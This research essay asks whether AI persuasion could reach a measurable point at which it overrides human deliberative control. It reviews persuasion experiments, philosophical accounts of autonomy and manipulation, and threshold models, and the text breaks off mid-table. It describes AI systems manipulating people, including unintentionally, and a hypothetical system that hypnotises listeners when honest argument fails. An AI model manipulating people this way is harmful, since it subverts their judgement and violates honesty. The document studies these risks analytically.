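# Is there a measurable threshold at which AI persuasion overrides human deliberative control?

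## Persuasion, manipulation and how their effects are measured

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or does by communicating with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, shift people's stated views further than expert human persuaders do in controlled text conversations. The result does not establish whether AI persuasion has a further stage at which a person's resistance (conviction, knowledge, training or anything else that lowers the effect) no longer changes the outcome, or whether anyone could measure where such a stage begins.

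Some well-known people expect AI to reach such a threshold. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, according to Lee's *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* (2023). Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, warned in October 2026 that a superintelligent AI might "one-shot" even him, meaning win him over at the first attempt, though he gave no evidence that such systems exist, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026). The economist Bryan Caplan is doubtful, and says in *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023) that there is an upper bound on how persuasive any being can ever be. Caplan and Musk could both be right, since that limit might still be higher than most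 people can resist.

Testing any of these claims requires a way to tell persuasion from other kinds of influence and a way to measure how much a conversation influences people.

### Forms of influence

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed definitions of persuasion and manipulation by AI. It uses persuasion as an umbrella term that covers rational persuasion and manipulation but not coercion. For example, a man who wants his friend to stop smoking could use any of the three.

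Rational persuasion works through reasons, evidence and sound argument. For example, a man might tell his friend that smoking raises her risk of lung cancer and heart disease, and that quitting reverses some of the damage. She can check what he says and reject it.

Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way that degrades the other person's decision-making. For example, a man mocks a woman's habit in front of her colleagues until she quits out of shame, and never mentions its effect on her health.

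Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the persuader instils a false belief. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on computers and persuasion, lists the claim that a single puff causes instant, irreversible brain damage as an example of persuading with false information.

Coercion works through what El-Sayed and colleagues call "irresistible incentives", such as a threat of physical harm. For example, a man tells a woman he will hit her unless she hands over a packet.

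In each case he has the same decent goal, and she may well stop smoking. Only the process differs. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore distinguish between harm from the process and harm in the outcome. Rational persuasion can lead to a harmful outcome, as when good reasons convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal and nobody in the conversation knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Many philosophers consider manipulation wrong even when it ends well, because it fails to respect the other person's capacity to think the matter through.

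The definitions for AI are more exact. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change a belief, preference or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is also likely to convince users, but it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. Definitions of manipulation by humans usually require the manipulator to act intentionally and covertly. The definition for AI outputs requires neither, so a chatbot can manipulate people even if nobody, including its developer, intended it to. Altman seems to have moved towards this concern. By October 2025, he was more worried about AI persuading people accidentally than about an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary of Conversations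 with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

Reasons and manipulation are harder to tell apart in a real conversation. Suppose the man asks his friend to picture her children at her hospital bed. This might remind her of a relevant consideration she had pushed aside, or it might pressure her against her own considered judgement. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotion can be part of sound deliberation and concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

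Their scheme also has a gap that matters for the claims of Altman and Musk. They define persuasion as influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist, and they class irresistible influence as coercion, which relies on threats or force. A friendly conversation that nobody could resist, but that contained no threat, would fit neither category. Whether it would take away a person's deliberative control (the capacity to form, keep and revise beliefs and decisions by weighing reasons, and to refuse to engage) depends on how philosophers define autonomy.

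### The standard experiment

Most of the numbers on AI persuasion come from one kind of study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant passed a short writing test and received one political issue at random. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in a text box. Most were then randomly assigned to a conversation with a language model instructed to argue for a fixed position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could run from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' mean second ratings.

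Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance, in everything else that could affect a rating, such as age, party, mood and the morning's news. The choice of control also matters. In the 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so that both groups spent time typing to a partner but only the treatment group was given an argument. They also did not tell targets whether the partner was a human or a machine.

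An example with invented ratings shows the arithmetic. Eight people rate the statement "Every large town should close its centre to cars". Four then talk to a persuader who argues for the closure, and the other four have a neutral chat.

| Group | First ratings | Mean | Second ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 20, 40, 50, 70 | 45 | 35, 50, 60, 75 | 55 |
| Neutral chat | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 45 | 34, 41, 49, 64 | 47 |

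The group that met the persuader rose by 10 points, from 45 to 55. The neutral group rose by 2, from 45 to 47, without hearing any argument, perhaps because being asked twice makes people think again. The estimated effect is therefore 55 − 47 = 8 points. In real data the groups rarely start at exactly the same level, so researchers correct for the difference by including each person's first rating in the calculation.

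This calculation gives a persuader who shifts opinion by 8 points with accurate statistics the same score as one who does so with invented statistics. The experiment measures persuasion in the broad sense, which includes both giving reasons and manipulation. Telling them apart takes further work, such as checking the claims in the transcripts.

### Units, uncertainty and time

Researchers would report the result above as 8 percentage points (pp), counting one point of the rating scale as one percentage point. The figure is a distance on that scale, not the share of people who changed their minds. It also differs from a percentage change. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved ratings 2.94 pp further than a 200-word message by the same model. Because the message's own effect was small, that difference made the conversation 41 percent more persuasive.

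In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) illustrates a shift of about 10 points with the example of someone mildly opposed to beer who chats with the barman and leaves feeling lukewarm about beer, but still prefers white wine.

Percentage points mean something different when the outcome is something people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found an effect of 19.7 pp on signing real petitions, or roughly 20 more signatures per hundred people. For donations out of a £1 bonus, 1 pp is an average of one penny per person. The petition study also found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes correlate with its effects on behaviour. Most of the experiments measure ratings, which seriously limits what they can show about a loss of control over decisions.

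Some studies instead report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings spread around their mean. Dividing an effect by the SD allows comparison between a study that used a 0–100 scale and one that used a 1–7 scale. If ratings have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 8 pp equals 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. On an issue where people agree more closely and the SD is 16, the same 8 pp equals 0.5 SD. A larger effect in SD can therefore reflect less varied ratings rather than stronger persuasion.

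Every estimate also depends partly on chance, because people are assigned to groups at random. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they computed would contain the true effect. For two groups of *n* people each, with standard deviation *s*, the interval extends about 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*) on either side of the estimate, a distance called the margin of error. With a standard deviation of 25 and 500 people per group, the margin is about 3 pp, so an estimate of 8 pp has an interval from about 5 to 11 pp. With four people per group, as in the example above, the margin is about 35 pp, and the estimate is too imprecise to be useful.

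Adjusting for the first ratings also narrows the margin. People who agreed strongly before tend to agree strongly afterwards, so the adjustment leaves less variation unexplained. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the margin is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which reduces it from about 3.1 to 1.9 percentage points.

The second rating comes straight after the conversation, so some teams contact the same people again later to measure how long the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained after one month. In the comparison with experts, 2,782 targets rated their issues again after five to ten months. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9), which is no longer distinguishable from zero.

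Follow-ups also bear on an old objection to these studies, that participants give the answers they think the researchers want. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, effects that persist for months are hard to explain that way. But this argument applies only to the part of the effect that persisted. The other 11 points could have disappeared because participants forgot, because they encountered opposing arguments, or because some of the original change came from answers given to please the researchers.

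### Average shifts and changed minds

An effect in percentage points is an average, and very different individual changes can produce the same average. If ten people each move 10 points towards the persuader's position, the mean shift is 10 points. It is also 10 points if one person moves from 0 to 100 and the other nine do not move.

A mean shift of 10 points can come from ten people who each move 10 points, or from one person who moves 100 while the other nine do not move. These are opposite findings about resistance. In the first case, people seem to have heard an argument and given it some weight. In the second, nine people resisted completely and one did not resist at all, which is closer to what Musk described, though confined to a minority. Readers cannot distinguish the two cases from the mean alone, but they can from the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is 0 in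 the first case and 30 in the second.

The average shift also doesn't show how many people changed sides. If ten people each move from 30 to 40, they all still disagree with the statement. If they move from 45 to 55, the average shift is still 10 points, but all ten have gone from opposing the statement to supporting it.

Some studies report how many people switch from opposing a position to supporting it. In the expert comparison, 48 percent of targets who began opposed ended up supporting the position after talking to AI, against 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of human persuaders. These shares are large compared with the average effect of about 13 pp, partly because people who already agree pull the average down. Someone who starts at 90 on the rating scale can rise by 10 points at most. In the 2025 experiments, the average persuasive conversation had an effect of 9.4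 pp across all targets and 15.2 pp among those who initially disagreed. Some of the 48 percent would probably have switched after a neutral chat too, because ratings just below the midpoint easily drift above it, so the gap between AI and human persuaders is better evidence than the raw share.

Effects on donations can be split in a similar way, into how many people give and how much each donor gives. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers, AI raised 14.7 pence more per person out of the £1 bonus. The share of people who gave anything rose by only 6.0 percentage points. Much of the gain came from donors giving more, on average 12.9 pence each.

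Counting converts still doesn't show how many people changed their minds in each direction. No one can have the persuasive conversation and the neutral chat at the same moment, so no experiment of this kind observes the effect on a single person. Suppose 40 in 100 people support a policy after a neutral chat and 50 in 100 after a persuasive one. The persuasive chat may have won over ten people, or it may have won over fifteen and annoyed five others into dropping their support.

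## What deliberative control is and how it can be lost

A researcher can show that a conversation moved someone's opinion 10 points without knowing whether that person was in control of the change. Philosophers have argued for half a century about what this control is, mostly under the name of personal autonomy, or self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but no consensus on why. The right test depends on the reason. If brainwashing is a threat because it stops people responding to reasons, researchers should vary the reasons and see whether decisions change. If it is a threat because people would object once they knew about it, researchers should tell people how they were influenced and ask whether they object.

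Five examples make the accounts easier to compare:

- A proof: a student believes that there is a largest prime number. Her teacher shows her Euclid's proof that there isn't one, and she changes her mind, as does everyone who follows it.
- A hypnotist: a man wakes from a trance and gives £50 to the hypnotist's theatre. He doesn't remember the suggestion, and invents a reason when his wife asks. Real hypnosis is almost certainly much weaker than this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, so the example assumes the kind found in films.
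- A cult recruit: over several months a group cuts a woman off from her friends, keeps her short of sleep and teaches her that doubt is a sin. She now endorses the group wholeheartedly.
- Selected facts: a campaigner wants a town to close its swimming pool. He tells a resident the repair bill and the winter attendance, both correct, and leaves out that the pool is full all summer. The resident signs the petition.
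- Fast claims: a chatbot makes 30 factual claims about the pool in nine minutes, one every 18 seconds. At two minutes per claim, checking them all would take an hour. The resident checks none of them and agrees.

### Endorsing one's own motives

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" is the starting point for much of the later work. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. In a lecture, Frankfurt (2005) traced these attitudes to people's ability to step back from their own minds, observe what they feel, and approve or disapprove of it.

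Frankfurt's best-known example compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to resist that craving. When he fails, he can truthfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College. The wanton also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and couldn't resist it if he tried. The philosopher Scanlon explains that Frankfurt still holds that this addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug. But he lacks free will, because it's only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is one he wants to act on.

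Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) emphasizes ability more. It defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. A person can have this capacity without ever using it on a particular desire.

Gary Watson made the standard objection in 1975. If a desire needs a higher desire's backing to count as a person's own, the higher desire seems to need backing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt originally answered that a person can end this regress by committing decisively to a desire, which Watson called arbitrary. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recounts that Frankfurt later conceded the point and called his earlier notion "terribly obscure". Frankfurt turned instead to satisfaction, which roughly means that nothing in a person is pushing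 to change the desire. Because satisfaction is only the absence of such a push, it needs no further approval.

Satisfaction may stop the regress, but it makes the cult recruit's case harder to explain. She has no wish to change anything about her devotion, so her decisions count as her own. The strict form of the account ignores how she came to have her attitudes and whether they are reasonable, so even the hypnotised man counts as in control if he feels no objection to his urge to donate.

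### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), asked how a decision would have changed if the reasons had been different. Their subject was moral responsibility, but what they call guidance control is close to deliberative control. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the conditions. An action must come from the agent's own "mechanism", which means roughly the way the agent came to act, and that mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. Moderate responsiveness combines two conditions:

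- Receptivity: there are possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to act otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These situations form an understandable pattern.
- Reactivity: in at least one possible situation of this kind, the agent also acts otherwise for that reason.

Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, which shows some receptivity to reasons. But if she would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million, the pattern makes no sense and she fails the condition.

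Fischer and Ravizza require reactivity in only one situation because they think that anyone who can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on any such reason. Many critics reject this view, and Fischer (2010) says in *Precis of My Way* that he could give it up and keep his main claims.

A skilled enough hypnotist might implant a way of deciding that responds sensibly to reasons. Fischer argues that this mechanism would still not belong to the hypnotized person, so it would fail his requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. On his account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which involves having certain beliefs about themselves as agents.

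Todd and Tognazzini object with the example of Tony, who can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, except for one person whose pain he is unable to see as a reason. Tony slaps that person. His mechanism recognises reasons in nearly every other case and can act on them, so he has guidance control. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see.

The cult recruit may be much like Tony. She compares prices, argues about train times and would leave the building in a fire, but she does not register evidence against the leader. If control depends on her reasoning in general, she has it. Todd and Tognazzini consider several repairs. The most useful one for analysing persuasion requires the agent to be able to recognise the reason actually present, so a target who is sensible about everything except the decision at hand has lost control of that decision.

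On this account, the resident in the swimming pool case keeps control because he responds well to the figures he has. He lacks information, but Fischer treats knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility.

### The history of an attitude

Alfred Mele's cases of Chuck and Sweet Sally, which De Marco and Cyr quote, suggest that responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have their values. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but had reservations about it. He freely set out to get rid of those reservations, succeeded, and has now stalked and killed a homeless man. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth and wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, because manipulators have replaced her values with Chuck's overnight. Both now endorse what they want to do, but Chuck seems responsible in a way that Sally does not, and the only relevant difference is how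 they got their values.

In the early 1990s, John Christman built an account of autonomy on this kind of difference. Roughly, an attitude is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her lack of resistance counts only if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. The cult recruit doesn't meet the last condition, because sleep loss, isolation and a ban on doubt are the sort of thing that would stop her from noticing what was happening.

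One objection to a demanding history condition is that it would leave no one autonomous, because parents and schools shape children long before the children can assess what they are learning. The usual reply is that an ordinary upbringing builds the ability to question what it teaches, while indoctrination removes that ability. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer instead thinks people can be responsible even if someone designed them at the start of their lives, but not if someone directly manipulates them at the time they act.

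Incompatibilists reject both lines because they think any cause outside our control that determines our motives undermines autonomy. They may be right, but if all our motives have such causes, then on their view Euclid's proof undermines autonomy just as the hypnotist does, and the view doesn't help us tell persuaders apart.

### Independence from other people

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz says autonomy requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. In Raz's account, coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". By this standard, the pool campaigner interfered with the resident's independence even though every figure was correct.

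Relational accounts, which developed partly in feminist philosophy, add that other people can damage autonomy by undermining self-respect and self-trust. Someone who has learned to think her own judgement is worthless may reason competently and still defer to whoever is speaking. This could apply to the fast claims if they leave the resident feeling that he isn't entitled to a view about the pool.

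Independence can't mean freedom from all influence, since people depend on doctors, teachers and friends for most of what they know. Judging that someone lacks independence can also be condescending. Responding to a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, Sarah Skwire suggested that they call sales practices manipulative because they consider consumers' choices irrational. Critics of relational accounts worry about similar condescension towards people who choose an obedient life, such as nuns. Defenders can reasonably reply that the test is how someone regards her own judgement, and that a nun may choose obedience with complete confidence in hers, but this makes independence hard to measure from outside.

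### Manipulation as a way of losing control

Unlike accounts of autonomy, which describe the control a target keeps, accounts of manipulation describe what the persuader does. On the simplest account, manipulation bypasses reason. This fits hypnosis and the popular idea of subliminal advertising, but not guilt trips, nagging or gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement), because their victims are still thinking. Massimo Renzo therefore argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypassing it.

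Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Presenting selected facts fits this definition well, since the resident can't see what is missing. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but hard to miss. A defender can reply that people who notice a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration, so if they give in, they have acted on a bad reason but haven't been manipulated. This reply keeps the definition consistent but departs from how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation".

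Robert Noggle's broader trickery account, from 1996, holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. Noggle defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals, such as by lying to them or making them feel guilty about nothing. The account has trouble explaining why nagging and emotional blackmail are manipulative, since they can work on a person with no false beliefs.

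Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of those cases as pressure. In their example, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. In 2025 Noggle tried to unify trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. On this account, pressure induces a failure of will, in which people act against their own better judgement. Pressure probably doesn't always work this way, since the patient might sensibly decide to take the drug to keep a good relationship with his doctor.

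Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He deliberately leaves "sufficiently" open, because a sign warning of deer needs less reflection than a mortgage. One of his test cases is a campaign advertisement that uses accurate quotations out of context to make an opponent look ridiculous and scary. He adds that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. In an interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he gave AI and social media as reasons for a new definition, since they can manipulate people into giving up hours of their time.

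Some of these accounts depend on what the manipulator thinks. In one version of the trickery account, the persuader must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, and it's unclear whether a chatbot regards anything as faulty. Michael Klenk proposes instead that manipulators don't care whether their methods reveal reasons to the target. Software that keeps whichever message gets the most agreement fits this description, even without any hidden intention.

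The table shows how the accounts apply to the five examples. For the first four accounts, "yes" means that the target loses control. For the rest, it means that the persuader manipulates the target. "Depends" means that the answer depends on details the example doesn't give.

| Account | Proof | Hypnotist | Cult recruit | Selected facts | Fast claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | No | Depends | No | No | No |
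| Responding to reasons | No | Yes | Depends | No | Depends |
| History | No | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| Independence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Bypassing reason | No | Yes | Depends | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Depends | Yes | No |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Insufficient engagement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

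The proof is compatible with deliberative control on every account. The accounts disagree most about the selected facts, because they differ on whether control requires only that people reason well with the information they have, or also that nobody has rigged that information. Whether the fast claims undermine control depends mostly on facts that the example leaves out, such as whether the claims are true and whether the resident would have noticed if they weren't.

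A person can also be manipulated without losing deliberative control. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people usually still make their own choices and so keep their autonomy. This seems right about a clumsy guilt trip, which most people can ignore, but wrong about the cult. It is safer to say that manipulation can reduce control, by a little or a lot.

Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation cannot be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions. In his view, influences resemble clear cases of manipulation more or less closely, with no sharp boundary. If Cohen is right, researchers will not discover an exact point at which persuasion becomes manipulation, but they could still choose one and justify it, as doctors do when they define high blood pressure.

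### Three tests of control

No single account handles all five examples well, but together they suggest three questions that researchers could put to a particular decision.

The reasons test is whether worse reasons would have led to a different decision. It comes most directly from Fischer and Ravizza, who hold the way of deciding fixed and imagine different reasons. It also has support from Sunstein and from Claudia Mills, who says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and don't care whether they are good. If the student is following Euclid's proof, she should get stuck when given a version with a gap in the middle. Changing the case for donating would make no difference to the hypnotised man, since he never heard one. Experimenters can run a similar test on groups by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones.

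The refusal test is whether the target could have declined to listen or act. Raz's condition of independence supports it, as does the account of manipulation as pressure. The test doesn't require that the target could have declined to believe. A student who has understood every step of a proof can't simply decide to reject it, and it wouldn't be admirable if she could, but she could have skipped the lesson. The result can also depend on when the test is applied. The cult recruit could probably have walked out of the first meeting, but by the fourth month, leaving would mean losing every friend she has left.

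A decision passes the review test if the target stands by it after learning how the persuader influenced it. Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts support the test because it requires endorsement, and Christman's does because it considers the process behind the decision. The test also captures the sense of betrayal Sunstein describes and reveals hidden influence. The pool resident would have responded to weaker figures and could have kept walking, so he passes the other tests. He fails the review test because he wants his signature back when he hears about the summer crowds.

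| Test | Proof | Hypnotist | Cult recruit | Selected facts | Fast claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Depends |
| Refusal | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Review | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails | Depends |

The cult recruit shows why review is unreliable on its own. Suppose someone explains to her that the group kept her tired because tired people argue less, and cut off her friends because they would have asked questions. She says she knows, and she's grateful, because her pride would never have let her see the truth otherwise. She has full information and stands by her decision, but the group also shaped the standards she uses to judge it. The more thorough the influence, the more likely she is to approve of it, so a researcher who relied on review alone would tend to miss the most serious cases.

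Her approval should therefore count for little unless she also passes the other tests, which are whether evidence of the leader's fraud could change her mind and whether she could leave for a month and come back if she wanted to. If she reviewed her approval after that month, her judgment would be worth more than one made while still with the group, though some of the influence might remain.

Review can also wrongly suggest that a person lost deliberative control. A man might accept a sound argument for a new tax, then disown his view when he learns that the argument came from a chatbot or from a party he dislikes. He has failed the test, but his original decision may have been well reasoned. Researchers would need to distinguish people who object to the method of persuasion from those who object to its source.

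The example of the fast claims shows why each test needs evidence. If 30 false claims would have impressed the resident just as much, he fails the reasons test, because his agreement depends on the number of claims rather than their content. He passes if he would have recognized the claims as false from what he already knew. He also passes the refusal test, since he could close the window at any time. We can't know whether he would keep his view after an hour of checking until someone tests it.

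### Irresistible persuasion

Nobody who follows Euclid's proof can resist its conclusion, and the proof passes every test. A persuader could therefore succeed every time without taking away anyone's control. The scheme of El-Sayed and colleagues has no place for a friendly conversation that nobody could resist. This would fill that gap, since some of these conversations would be very good rational persuasion.

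Fischer's work on responsibility supports this. He distinguishes guidance control, which doesn't require any alternative, from regulative control, which is the power to do otherwise. In an example he borrows from John Locke, a man decides for his own reasons to stay in a room, not knowing that the door is locked. The man couldn't have left, but he stays voluntarily because the lock plays no part in his decision. Ribeiro (2016), in *Revisiting Frankfurt on Freedom and Responsibility*, likewise argues that people can be responsible for choices that an irresistible force constrains.

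The locked room has a close equivalent in persuasion. Suppose an AI system always starts with an honest argument and uses hypnosis only if the argument fails. A woman hears the argument, thinks it over and agrees. Her agreement was certain from the start, but she reached it by her own reasoning. Her neighbour rejects the argument and is then hypnotised into agreeing. The system succeeds with both, but only the neighbour has lost guidance control.

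The opposing view is that the woman has lost something too. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit define freedom as the absence of domination. By this definition, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he liked. Similarly, a person who faces an irresistible persuader keeps her opinions only as long as it leaves them alone. The woman also fails the refusal test, at least for acting, because the system would have overridden her if she had said no.

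This objection is strong against the system with hypnosis in reserve but weak against the proof. Euclid's argument can convince people only that there is no largest prime, and the mathematics determines that conclusion. A persuader who could win everyone over to either side of any question would be much more worrying, because people's views would follow the persuader's choice of side, whatever the merits, and at least some of those people would fail the reasons test.

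Suppose, though, that a persuader could convince everyone but only argued for what the evidence supported. Its listeners could pass all three tests in every conversation. A republican would still have a reasonable objection if the persuader's owner could change that policy at any time, but the objection would be to the owner's power over the listeners, which no test of how they made their decisions would detect.

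## What a threshold would be, and the comparison with superhuman game playing

The three tests apply to a single decision by a single person, whereas Altman and Musk were talking about persuaders. Their claims imply a threshold somewhere between weak persuaders and very strong ones, but it is often unclear where people think that threshold lies. The essay *my brush with superhuman persuasion* complains that the term "superhuman persuasion" is loosely defined. It also predicts that any strict benchmark would soon become useless, presumably because developers would train their systems to do well on it. Even so, researchers first have to decide what to measure.

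### Three thresholds

The expert threshold is the point at which an AI system persuades better than the best human persuaders under the same conditions. AI has already crossed it in text conversation, and Clark (2026) called the evidence definitive in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*. But this threshold compares persuaders with each other, so crossing it shows little about how well people can resist. If the best human fundraiser persuades 3 people in 100 and an AI system persuades 4, the system has crossed the threshold even though 96 people in 100 still refuse.

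The saturation threshold is the point at which persuasion almost always succeeds, so how strongly a person resists barely changes the outcome. People usually have this threshold in mind when they compare persuasion with chess, where a beginner and a grandmaster both lose to a top program.

The control threshold is the point at which persuasion succeeds even though the target fails the tests of reasons, refusal and review. It concerns how a persuader succeeds rather than how often. A person can lose control in one conversation and keep it in the next, so anyone who claims that a system has crossed this threshold should also report a proportion, such as the share of its successes in which the target fails the tests.

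Governments and AI companies also draw lines for administrative reasons. A company might add safeguards once a model shifts ratings by 15 points on average. Such a line is like a speed limit of 30 miles an hour. The limit has to be set somewhere, and a good one reflects real risks, but driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 31. A model could cross the company's line without crossing any of the three thresholds.

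Four invented persuaders show how far the thresholds come apart:

| Persuader | Expert threshold | Saturation threshold | Control threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor who presents a sound proof | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| AI debater who honestly persuades half of its listeners, where human experts persuade a third | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Subliminal trick that moves 2% of people | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
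| Hypnotist from a film | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

A sound proof such as Euclid's works equally well whether a person or a machine teaches it, so the AI tutor succeeds almost every time but does no better than a good human teacher.

The subliminal trick is the opposite case. Suppose a cinema flashes the name of a drink too briefly for anyone to notice, and 2 viewers in 100 buy a drink they would not otherwise have bought. Those two people did not weigh any reasons, had no chance to decline the message and would probably object if they found out. The trick overrides their control, but a researcher who looked only at the size of the effect would dismiss it, because it fails on the other 98 viewers and a competent salesman would sell more drinks.

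### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, a system named after Arpad Elo that the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the World Chess Federation adopted in 1970. The ratings estimate a player's strength from game results, because nobody can determine it from a list of moves. A player gains points for winning and loses points for losing, and gains more for beating a stronger opponent.

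If one player's rating is *D* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91 percent. The table also shows what happens if the weaker player trains hard and gains 100 points.

| Stronger player's lead | Expected score | Expected score after the weaker player gains 100 points |
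|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 50% |
| 200 | 76% | 64% |
| 400 | 91% | 85% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Training that raises the weaker player's rating by 100 points hardly affects the result against a far stronger opponent. It lowers the stronger player's expected score by 14 percentage points in an almost even match, but by less than one percentage point when the stronger player leads by 800 rating points.

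A weaker player's chances shrink quickly as the rating gap grows. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates a personal rating of about 1100. Elo's formula gives a player with that rating one chance in 500 against a master rated 2200, one in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen at 2853, and one in 1.3 million against the chess program Stockfish 14 at 3549. The formula is crude for such large gaps, and titotal thinks the true chance against Stockfish is probably lower, about the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

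Chess programs became unbeatable by moving further along this curve, which also describes a club player beating a beginner. No point on it marks the start of a new kind of chess. If persuasion is like chess in this respect, an AI system could reach saturation just by getting better at what human persuaders already do.

### A logistic model of persuasion

Elo's idea carries over to persuasion if each persuader has a strength *S* and each target a resistance *R* on the same scale. The probability of success is then

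P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − R)))

where *e* is about 2.718. This is called a logistic model. It has the same curve as Elo's formula, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 Elo points. Resistance depends on the topic as well as the person, since someone may be easy to persuade about phone contracts and almost impossible to persuade about God.

The model is easiest to use with odds, the number of successes per failure. A 50 percent chance of success means odds of 1, and a 99 percent chance means odds of 99. Adding a given amount to someone's resistance multiplies the odds by the same factor, however strong the persuader is.

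A realistic factor is 0.58, the odds ratio that *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports for a short training exercise that made people harder for AI to persuade. In the model, the exercise adds about 0.54 to a person's resistance, or 95 Elo points.

| Chance of success without training | Odds | Odds × 0.58 | Chance of success with training | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.064 | 6.1% | 3.9 |
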